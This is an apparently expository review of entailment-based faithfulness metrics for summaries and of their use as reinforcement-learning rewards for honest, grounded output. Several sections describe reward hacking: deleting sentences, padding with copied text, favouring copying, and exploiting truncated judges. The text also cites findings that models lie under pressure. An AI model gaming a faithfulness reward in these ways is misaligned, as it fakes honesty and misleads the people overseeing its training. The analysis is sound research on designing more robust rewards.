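# What the record of entailment-based faithfulness metrics predicts for automated honesty rewards

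## How an entailment model becomes a score and then a reward

Natural language inference (NLI), or textual entailment, is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 2019, researchers in automatic summarization turned models built for this task into faithfulness metrics, which score whether a summary states only what its source document supports. Other researchers then measured in some detail how those metrics fail. Similar scorers now supply rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, with the aim of making language models grounded and truthful. Any of these scorers, from a small classifier to a large language model prompted to do the same job, can be called an "entailment judge". The known faults of the metrics should help predict what a model will learn when it is trained with one of these judges.

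### Premise, hypothesis and three labels

The premise is the text that serves as evidence, and the hypothesis is the text being tested. A natural language inference (NLI) model assigns the pair a probability for each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The instructions to crowd workers in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) explained the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" because dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" because the dogs may be fully grown and there may be no stick.

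The workers could use the caption and what they knew about the world, so entailment here means what an ordinary reader would accept as definitely true, which is looser than logical consequence. The labels also depend partly on convention. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking, and Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying each pair of sentences to one scene. Even so, when they collected four more labels for each of about 57,000 pairs, all five labels matched for only 58% of them, and agreement was lowest for the neutral label. Premises also average only 14 words and hypotheses 8, while a news article runs to dozens of sentences. In *SUMMAC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) blamed this mismatch for much of the metrics' poor early performance.

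### Why a faithful summary should be entailed

*Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a source document should entail everything in its summary. In one of its examples, a news sentence reported that Prince George could be days away from becoming an older brother, as the duchess was due to give birth to her second child. A summarization system shortened this to say that Prince George was due to give birth to her second child. Nearly every word of the summary appears in the source, so counting shared words would not expose the mistake, but a model that tests whether one sentence follows from another might.

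Falke and colleagues pointed out that a neutral label marks an error in a summary, because a summary should not add information, although the same label is harmless between two captions. The simplest entailment score therefore uses the document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, and the score is the model's probability of entailment. Any probability the model gives to neutral or contradiction lowers the score.

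Early evidence modestly favoured the idea. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, five summaries per article, then correlated several automatic scores with the human judgments. The correlation was 0.43 for the entailment score and at most 0.20 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A correlation of 0.43 still leaves much unexplained, and the entailment score's correlation with judgments of whether the summaries were true was lower, at 0.26.

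### Supported, true, believed

That drop reflects a distinction the literature often blurs, between being supported by the source and being true. One of the BBC articles describes how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but never gives the year of the election. The journalist's own summary correctly places the election in 2016.

Faithfulness, or groundedness, means stating only what a given source supports, and by that standard "2016" is an error. Factuality, or truthfulness, means stating what is true of the world, and by that standard the summary is correct. Honesty means asserting what one believes and not creating false impressions. Suppose a language model writes the same sentence. If the model dates the election to 2016 whenever someone asks neutrally, the sentence is honest. If it otherwise answers 2015 and writes 2016 only because the user seems to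 want that year, the sentence is dishonest, though still true. The article and the summary are identical in both cases, so a judge that compares only those two texts cannot tell whether the sentence is honest.

*Truthful AI* (2021), a long proposal for standards of AI truthfulness, puts the last two properties into logic, and faithfulness to a document $D$ fits the same mould:

$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
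$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Faithful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow D \text{ supports } S)$$

The formula for honesty captures only the first half of the definition above, since a speaker can mislead with sentences it believes. A system that states nothing also satisfies all three formulas perfectly, a loophole that *Truthful AI* notes for its own definitions. This loophole matters more once someone trains a model to satisfy the definition.

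A high "factuality" score in this literature usually measures faithfulness to the source. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven datasets, defines factual consistency as agreement with the source, regardless of real-world facts, but uses "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) still found overlapping and inconsistent definitions across the field.

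Measurements also show that faithfulness, factual accuracy and honesty do not always go together. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compares texts that models wrote from true data with texts they wrote from deliberately falsified data. Mean faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was only 0.05 lower for the falsified data. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to state falsehoods, then asked them neutral questions about the same matter to establish what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs and lied more often. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score of all the models.

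### Errors that recombine and errors that add

Maynez and colleagues sort a summary's departures from its source into two kinds. A departure is intrinsic when the system misrepresents material in the source. The Goldsmith article mentions Sadiq Khan as a likely rival, but one system called him a "former London mayor". A departure is extrinsic when the system adds material that the source lacks, such as the first name "Nigel" that another system gave Goldsmith. Added material is extrinsic even when it is correct, as "2016" is.

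Intrinsic and extrinsic errors correspond only loosely to the NLI labels. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats intrinsic errors as contradictions and extrinsic errors as neutral, but its own example of an intrinsic error doesn't fit. From "Jenny likes dancing. Bob likes playing football", a system produces "Jenny likes playing football". This wrongly recombines parts of the source, but a careful NLI model would label it neutral, because Jenny may like both. A metric that penalised only contradictions would therefore miss some intrinsic errors as well as the extrinsic ones, which is a good reason to score by the probability of entailment.

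Treating every addition as an error was also a reasonable shortcut at the time. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported material in more than 70% of the systems' summaries, most of it extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false. Laban and colleagues cite that result as grounds for flagging anything unsupported, though they grant that a summary with accurate background information is "accurate but inconsistent". The shortcut works less well when the writer knows more. The journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material 73% of the time, and the researchers presumed it to be true. Among the systems, 6.6% of extrinsic additions were true for a model pretrained on a large body of general text, compared with 2.2% for an older model without pretraining. As models know more, a metric that checks for support will presumably mark down more true sentences.

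### How researchers grade a metric

Researchers evaluate a metric by running it on texts that people have labelled faithful or unfaithful. Three measures are common in the literature, and they are based on different aspects of the metric's performance.

Balanced accuracy requires a threshold: the metric accepts every text that scores above it and rejects the rest. Let $TP$ be the number of faithful texts it accepts, $FN$ the faithful texts it rejects, $TN$ the unfaithful texts it rejects and $FP$ the unfaithful texts it accepts. Then

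$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on faithful texts with the success rate on unfaithful ones. Plain accuracy would mislead because the datasets are lopsided. In one of the six that Laban and colleagues assembled, people had judged 90.6% of the summaries faithful, so a metric that accepted every summary would have 90.6% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss. The threshold is the weak point because Laban and colleagues tuned a separate one for each dataset using labelled examples, which someone applying the metric to a new kind of text does not have.

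ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. One moves the threshold through its whole range, plots the share of faithful texts accepted against the share of unfaithful texts wrongly accepted, and takes the area under the resulting curve. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen faithful text $y^+$ outscores a randomly chosen unfaithful text $y^-$, with ties counting half:

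$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(y^+) > s(y^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(y^+) = s(y^-)\big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two texts may belong to different source documents.

Pairwise consistency removes that last freedom. For each of $n$ documents $x_i$ there is a faithful summary and a minimally altered unfaithful version of it, and the measure is the share of pairs that the metric puts in the right order:

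$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i, y_i^+) > s(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

In an example with two documents, the faithful summary of the first scores 0.9 and the altered one 0.8. For the second, the scores are 0.4 and 0.3. The faithful summary scores higher in both pairs, so consistency is 100%. But the altered summary of the first document outscores the faithful summary of the second, so AUC is 0.75 and no threshold separates the faithful summaries from the altered ones.

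Real metrics show the same pattern. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) had people insert one error into each of several hundred news summaries and ran twelve metrics on the pairs. In its main set, BARTScore, which relies on the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the article, ordered 91.9% of the pairs correctly but had an AUC of only 60.1%. Q², a metric based on generated questions and answers, had a higher AUC, 64.2%, but ordered only 65.7% of the pairs correctly. A filter that must accept or reject single texts needs a good AUC and a reliable threshold. Consistency, the share of pairs ordered correctly, is more relevant to choosing between two answers to the same question, which reinforcement learning often does.

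### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and it writes by sampling from those probabilities. A scoring program gives each finished answer a number, called the reward. In each round of training, the policy writes answers, the program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. An entailment metric needs little change to become a reward. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded the policy with the logarithm of the entailment probability, using the article as premise and the finished summary as hypothesis.

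A second term usually holds the policy back. The KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

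where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The reason for the second term is that the reward is a stand-in for the quality the developers want. A policy that maximises the reward alone may find answers on which the scorer is wrong. Raising the reward without gaining that quality is called reward hacking. The KL penalty makes it more expensive, but it charges for every departure from the starting model, improvements included. Some recent training runs leave it out, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes.

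An entailment judge is attractive as a reward because it needs no reference answer. It compares the output with the input, so any document can serve as training material. Roit and colleagues contrast this with rewards based on human preferences, which require costly new judgments for each task, and with rewards for resembling a reference summary, which are only as good as the reference. The second problem is serious on the BBC data, where earlier work had found that only about 20% of the reference summaries follow from their articles, so training a model to resemble them would teach it to add claims the articles don't support.

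The same independence makes a high score easy to get. Maynez and colleagues warned that an entailment score "can easily be gamed", since a document always entails its own first sentence. They still used it to pick the highest-scoring of four systems' summaries for each article, and the share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%. Falke and colleagues had earlier used an older entailment model to pick among 100 candidates per article, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Both studies only selected among existing summaries, none of which had been written to score well.

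People and systems produced the texts behind every accuracy, AUC and consistency figure in this literature without regard to the metric, and a mistake on one text in twenty lowers the metric's score by a few points. When the metric becomes a reward, the policy learns to produce more of whatever scores well, including texts that score well only because the metric is wrong. A mistake that was rare in the benchmark can therefore become common in the output. The open question is whether the published record of those mistakes predicts which of them a trained model will learn to exploit.

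## Matching the size of the texts being compared

The first attempts to catch summary errors with entailment models went badly. The usual explanation is that the models were trained on pairs of short sentences but were then applied to whole news articles. Later experiments only partly support this, because better-trained models did well even on whole articles.

### Two early failures

When Falke and colleagues used an entailment model to choose among candidate summaries, it replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct ones with incorrect ones. A trial run had gone slightly better. It covered 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, and the summarizer's own first choice was wrong for 42.1% of them. Of the five entailment models in the trial, two raised this error rate and two lowered it by less than four percentage points. The fifth, a version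 of the general-purpose language model BERT, lowered it to 28.0%, but the researchers did not have it for the final test.

Falke and colleagues also tried an easier task, with 373 news sentences each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The best model scored the incorrect sentence at least as high as the correct one in 32.4% of cases, while people chose wrongly in 16.1%. One article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection the day after his death. A summarizer wrote that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave that sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Falke and colleagues suspected that news differs too much from the models' training text and that the models rely on shared words.

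In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave BERT a whole news article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. Its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing, at 51.5% after training on MNLI (a large collection of sentence pairs from several genres) and 52.1% after training on FEVER (a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia). The researchers had removed all neutral examples, in which the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, before training. This probably lowered the scores, because many summary errors are of that kind.

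Kryściński and colleagues' own model, FactCC, reached 74.2% with the same BERT architecture and equally long premises. Its training set held about a million artificial examples. A program took sentences from news articles and either paraphrased them, by translating them into another language and back, or corrupted them by adding a negation or swapping a name, number or pronoun. FactCC learned to judge each sentence against the full article. It also beat all five earlier models on Falke's sentence pairs, putting 30.0% of them in the wrong order. Long premises alone therefore did not make this type of classifier fail. Kryściński and colleagues attributed the failure of the other two models to the gap between their training data and news summaries. They argued against comparing sentence with sentence, because a summary sentence may draw on several places in the source.

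### Comparing sentence with sentence

Laban and colleagues took the opposite view in 2021. They argued that entailment models work well on summaries as long as they compare single sentences. Their paper opens with a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support in the document. When an entailment model read both texts whole, it gave a 0.91 probability of entailment. Their method, SummaC, instead runs the model on every pair of sentences. The results form a matrix with one row for each document sentence and one column for each summary sentence:

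| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

SummaC keeps the highest value in each column, since one supporting sentence is enough. The three values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the last of them exposes the unsupported sentence. Their average, 0.67, becomes the score of the summary. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that document sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$, the rule for a document of $M$ sentences and a summary of $N$ sentences is

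$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}.$$

Deleting the third sentence leaves scores of 0.98 and 0.99, which raises the average to 0.985. Replacing it with a correct sentence that scores 0.99 raises the average to 0.987. The two results are nearly equal, although deletion leaves the reader with less information. Deletion also carries no risk of a new mistake, so training a policy on this score would probably favor it.

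The rule above is the "zero-shot" version, SummaC-ZS, which needs no training beyond that of the entailment model. Its weakness is that each sentence's score depends on a single extreme value. Suppose an entailment model wrongly accepts one unrelated sentence in a hundred as support for a claim, and its mistakes are independent. An unsupported claim checked against a 33-sentence article then has about a 28% chance of being wrongly accepted at least once. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses every value in the column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 equal bins between 0 and 1, then combines the counts using 50 learned weights. With only five bins, the counts for the first column above would be 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples.

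Across the benchmark's six datasets, SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy and SummaC-ZS 72.1%. An entailment model that read whole texts averaged 61.3%, and the best method without an entailment model averaged 69.4%. SummaC-ZS beat the whole-text model by 22.5 points on FactCC's test data but by only about one point on two other datasets. On one of those two, the one-sentence BBC summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, SummaC-ZS scored 58.4%, while a crude check for names missing from the article scored 63.3%.

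### How far the training data was to blame

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the units for two entailment models. One had learned from MNLI alone and the other from MNLI and VitaminC, a newer fact-checking dataset. These are the balanced accuracies under the zero-shot rule, in percent:

| Document units | Summary units | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | 72.1 |
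| Whole | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Paragraphs | Whole | 59.8 | 69.8 |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Two sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Whole | 58.7 | 68.4 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

With finer units, the MNLI model's score under the zero-shot rule rises almost 15 points, from 56.4% to a peak of 71.2%. Laban and colleagues describe a rise to 73.5%, but that figure comes from SummaC-Conv, which uses learned weights.

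The model that was also trained on VitaminC gains little from splitting the texts. It scores 72.1% both on whole texts and on pairs of sentences. Its best zero-shot result, 73.1%, comes from comparing each summary sentence with the entire document. Splitting only the document lowers its score, because a single source sentence rarely supports a summary of several sentences. With SummaC-Conv, the model scored between 74.3% and 74.7% when the summary was split into sentences, whether the document was split into paragraphs, two-sentence blocks or single sentences.

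Training on long texts cannot explain the difference. VitaminC's evidence is a single sentence with a median length of 26 words, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026). The dataset is distinctive because it pairs a claim with pieces of evidence that use similar words but state opposing facts, according to *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021). Much of this evidence comes from revisions to Wikipedia. One revision changes the description of Olympus Mons, on Mars, from the highest known mountain on any planet to the second-highest in the Solar System.

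This kind of contrast may matter most when the premise is long. Nearly every word of a news summary appears somewhere in the article, so a model that relies on shared words will score almost any summary as well supported. Training on VitaminC discourages this reliance because both versions of the evidence share most of their words with the claim. The table can't confirm or rule out this conjecture because the two entailment models also differ in architecture.

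The history of the zero-shot rule supports the same conclusion. Falke and colleagues had used this rule in 2019, taking the maximum over source sentences and the average over summary sentences, so whole-document input cannot explain their bad result. Laban and colleagues kept the rule and changed the model. On Laban's benchmark, one of the older models from Falke's study averaged 56.9%, and the newest model reached 72.1%. *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes, Herudek and Wang, 2020) had already repeated Falke's ranking with newer models and harder training examples, and reported a significant improvement.

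Length still matters, but the summary's length matters more than the document's. Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, trained a model on five sentence-pair datasets, including VitaminC, and tested it on longer texts without splitting them. Its performance fell as the hypothesis grew, probably because a longer hypothesis contains more claims that the premise might not support. When the hypothesis had at most 20 tokens (words or fragments of words), the model could handle premises far longer than any in its training, up to its input limit of about 512 tokens, where it had to truncate them. Beyond that limit, splitting the premise into sentences raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.21 to 0.41.

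For documents that fit into the model, splitting the text mostly made up for weak training. A well-trained model gained little when the source was split into smaller pieces, though it still did slightly better when given one summary sentence at a time.

### From sentences to single claims

A sentence can be partly right. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 separate facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A metric that gives such a sentence a single yes-or-no verdict either misses the unsupported facts or rejects the supported ones.

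FActScore therefore works on atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A language model first breaks the text into these statements. A checker then retrieves passages from a knowledge source, Wikipedia in this case, and marks each statement as supported or not. For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbf{1}\big[a \text{ is supported by } C\big].$$

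A system's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. Human checkers gave ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. In the paper's example, two texts score 66.7% and 10%, whereas a rule requiring full support would give both zero and hide the difference between them.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether a fact has support, that all facts matter equally, and that the source neither conflicts with itself nor repeats itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, keeps these assumptions. The formula also measures only precision, the share of stated facts that have support. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Two small open models, Alpaca and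 Vicuna, had similar scores of around 40%, but Vicuna stated about three times as many facts per biography.

The automatic score came within two points of the human score for every system, if one picked the better checker for each. Individual verdicts were less reliable. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts can cancel out when a system's score is averaged over many biographies, but a reward applies to a single answer, where errors are much less likely to cancel out.

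The score also depends on how the text is divided. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different FActScores. The average number of subclaims per biography that followed from the original text ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, depending on the method. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. Extracting only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician" gives a score of 100%. Extracting "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic" gives 0%, because both claims are false. Extracting four claims, one for each profession and one for the nationality, gives 50%.

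Some splitters also produce overlapping claims, each repeating the last and adding a detail. One fact then counts several times, and one mistake can cause several claims to fail. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any subclaim that the original sentence does not support, which removes unsupported claims but not the overlap among the rest.

### Claims that lose their context

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact and requires that a reader can judge it without the surrounding text. These two requirements tend to conflict. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. After a splitter extracts the claim, only the name "Ann Jansson" identifies her, and a page about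 another woman of that name appears to confirm the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this with 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims and rose to 74.7% when a language model first worked out whether the name was ambiguous and then added a detail to identify the person. Accuracy was much lower on claims that people had marked as unsupported, at 22.4% in atomic form and 38.8% after the rewriting.

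Adding context to a claim can make a correct fact look like an error. For example, a rewriter may expand "The album was released in 2018" to "The compilation album 'Blackpink in Your Area' was released in 2018", which also asserts that the album is a compilation. If the evidence confirms the date but not the type of album, the whole claim fails. Gunjal and Durrett estimated that between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims had this problem, depending on the rewriting prompt. A biography contains dozens of claims, so even the lower rate could affect many biographies.

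### Sentences that combine several others

Splitting the source into single sentences causes a similar problem. Suppose an article says, "The mayor opened the bridge on Monday. It cost £4 million." The summary "The mayor opened a £4 million bridge" is faithful, but neither sentence of the article entails it on its own. Laban and colleagues call this operation sentence fusion and name it as a limit of comparing single sentences. Dividing the summary into claims makes it possible to match the mayor's opening of the bridge to the first sentence, but checking the price still requires knowing what "it" refers to.

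The same gap can hide errors. In an example from *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (Chan, Zeng and Ji, 2023), a summary attributes a statement to the police commissioner of West Sussex, but the article attributes it to the commissioner of Sussex. A reader has to connect her full name and title with "Ms Bourne" and "she" to notice the error. The paper's detector missed it despite receiving the whole article, so access to the context does not guarantee that a model will use it.

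How much fusion matters depends on the texts. Schuster and colleagues saw little trouble from it in their applications, where most sentences made sense on their own. The BBC summaries are harder because each compresses an article into one sentence, which may be one reason SummaC-ZS gained so little on them. A reward based on comparing single sentences will tend to penalize faithful condensation and favor copying, since a sentence copied from the source always has a match.

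### Turning many scores into one

Aggregation combines the scores of many units into one score for the whole text. The mean weights every unit equally, the minimum takes the lowest score, and a weighted mean gives more weight to units that matter more. The table below shows how far the three can differ by applying them to the column maxima in SummaC's example (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) and to some altered versions of the summary. The weighted mean counts the third sentence four times, as if it carried the main point, and every other sentence once.

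| Summary | Mean | Minimum | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.98, 0.99, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Third sentence corrected to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Third sentence deleted | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Five copied sentences added, each 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| All three doubtful: 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The mean ranks the original summary, which has one unsupported sentence, slightly above the summary in which every sentence is doubtful. The minimum and the weighted mean reverse that order. A writer can also raise the mean from 0.67 to 0.88 by adding copied sentences to a summary with an unsupported one, but this padding doesn't raise the minimum. The minimum also matches how Falke and colleagues labelled their data, since they counted a summary as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect.

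The minimum nevertheless did worse on Laban and colleagues' benchmark, with 68.8% balanced accuracy against 72.1% for the mean. Under the minimum, a single mistaken rejection is enough to fail a faithful text. If a judge accepts 95% of supported units and its mistakes are independent, a faithful three-sentence summary would pass 86% of the time, but a faithful biography with 35 atomic facts, about the average for ChatGPT, would pass only 17% of the time. A better judge reduces this problem. Schuster and colleagues used a stronger entailment model and rechecked the most relevant source sentences, and found the minimum ahead of the mean by 0.2 points.

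A weighted mean avoids both extremes, but someone has to decide how much each fact matters. FActScore instead gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

None of the three rules penalises deleting a sentence, even one that carried the main point, because they score only what the text contains. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of facts per answer and the share of refusals alongside the score. A person comparing two systems can weigh all three figures, but the two additional figures affect training only if the reward includes them.

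## Checking claims against long sources

Dividing a summary into claims determines what to check, but with a long source the checker must also find the relevant passages. The news articles behind the early metrics run to a few hundred words. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) puts typical contracts at 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, while most deployed verifiers read only about 8,000 and so miss the rest of the contract.

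Liu and colleagues tested detectors of unsupported claims on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged about 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted unsupported passages into half of the answers. A detector with an 8,000-token window truncated 95% of the cases and had a recall of only 6% on the insertions, compared with 55% for a detector with a 32,000-token window. The low recall is odd, since missing evidence ought to make even true statements look unsupported. Used as a reward, the short-window detector would reinforce unsupported claims whenever the source was long.

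A larger window prevents truncation, but the evidence may still be scattered across the source. In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected television scripts averaging 309 lines of dialogue. Annotators marked about five relevant lines for each supported summary sentence.

Summaries of long texts also compress more. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) uses European human rights judgments whose summaries have one token for every 64 in the judgment. A story summary from the same study describes some captive young women as being in a desperate situation, unlike the enslaved men working in the open fields. A reader can reach that conclusion by comparing several scenes, though the story may never state it in one place.

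### Retrieve, widen, score

The usual workaround reduces the source to a few short excerpts for each summary sentence. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, introduced the version that later studies build on. Let the summary consist of sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and the document of sentences $d_1, \dots, d_n$. An encoder first turns each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the vector of summary sentence $s_j$ and $\mathbf{e}^D_i$ that of document sentence $d_i$, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

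$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}^D_i) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}^D_i}{\|\mathbf{e}_j\|\,\|\mathbf{e}^D_i\|}.$$

The method keeps the $K$ document sentences most similar to $s_j$, at positions $i_1, \dots, i_K$, and widens each one by adding $w$ neighbours on either side:

$$d_{j,k}^{(w)} = (d_{i_k-w}, \dots, d_{i_k}, \dots, d_{i_k+w}).$$

Any metric $\mathcal{M}$ designed for short texts then scores $s_j$ against each excerpt. The highest score counts for the sentence, and the mean over all sentences counts for the summary:

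$$\text{score}(s_j) = \max_{1 \le k \le K} \mathcal{M}\big(s_j, d_{j,k}^{(w)}\big), \qquad \text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{score}(s_j).$$

Bishop and colleagues used $K=3$ and $w=1$, so the metric uses at most nine source sentences in place of the whole article. Apart from the retrieval and the widening, the method is SummaC's zero-shot rule. Retrieval makes scoring much faster. Fifteen biomedical summaries took 8 seconds, compared with 134 seconds when the metric used every sentence of the articles.

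Choosing evidence by similarity is risky because a sentence can be on the same topic as a claim without supporting it. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "We discuss later whether" and then repeats the claim. They compared retrieval methods on contracts in which annotators had marked the relevant passages. When each method was set to find 80% of those passages, 31% of the results from the best untrained similarity method were relevant, compared with 41% for their entailment model. But retrieving by entailment requires running that model on every sentence, which loses most of the computation that retrieval would save.

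### What the maximum hides

Taking the maximum works when one passage contains all the support. Suppose clause $a$ on page 3 of a contract lets either party leave at any time with 30 days' notice, and clause $b$ on page 40 suspends this right for the first year. The summary "After the first year, either party may leave with 30 days' notice" is faithful, but it depends on both clauses. A metric may give it a high score against the two together but a low score against each alone, so the maximum is low. The summary "Either party may leave at any time with 30 days' notice" is unfaithful, but clause $a$ fully supports it, and clause $b$ cannot lower the maximum. The rule can therefore rank the unfaithful summary above the faithful one.

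Schuster and colleagues add a second pass to deal with this. They take the $K$ sentences that most strongly support the claim and the $K$ that most strongly contradict it, join them into one premise and run the entailment model again. On the contracts, with $K=5$, this raised the average F1 score from 0.415 to 0.528. F1 for detecting contradictions rose more, from 0.257 to 0.404. The second pass barely helped a version of the model that had also been trained on contracts, and with $K=5$ it made the results slightly worse. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) replaces the fixed rule with a model that learns how to combine 512-token chunks, but this model needs training examples from each new domain.

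### Whether people agree with the scores

Bishop and colleagues tested their method on LongSciVerify, a set of 90 expert-labelled, machine-written summaries of scientific papers, some biomedical and the rest mostly physics. They measured agreement with the experts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a metric and the experts rank the summaries identically and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. BARTScore reached 0.39 on the biomedical summaries and 0.49 on the others when applied to truncated papers, and 0.61 on both when applied to retrieved excerpts.

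These labels probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the annotators did not read the papers. They checked three sampled sentences per summary, and for each one they saw two source excerpts chosen by embedding similarity, as the metric's excerpts were. If the decisive passage was elsewhere, the annotators and the metric would both miss it and therefore agree. In a published example, an annotator accepted the sentence that the *fimH* gene "was detected in 98%" of certain bacterial samples. The excerpt attributes that figure to an earlier study by other researchers, but a reader of the summary could easily mistake it for the paper's own result.

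LongEval, an older set of 40 biomedical summaries, has labels from annotators who considered the whole article. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, ran newer judges on both sets, including Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a language model trained for fact-checking. The values of Kendall's tau were:

| Judge | LongSciVerify, biomedical | LongSciVerify, physics | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
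| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
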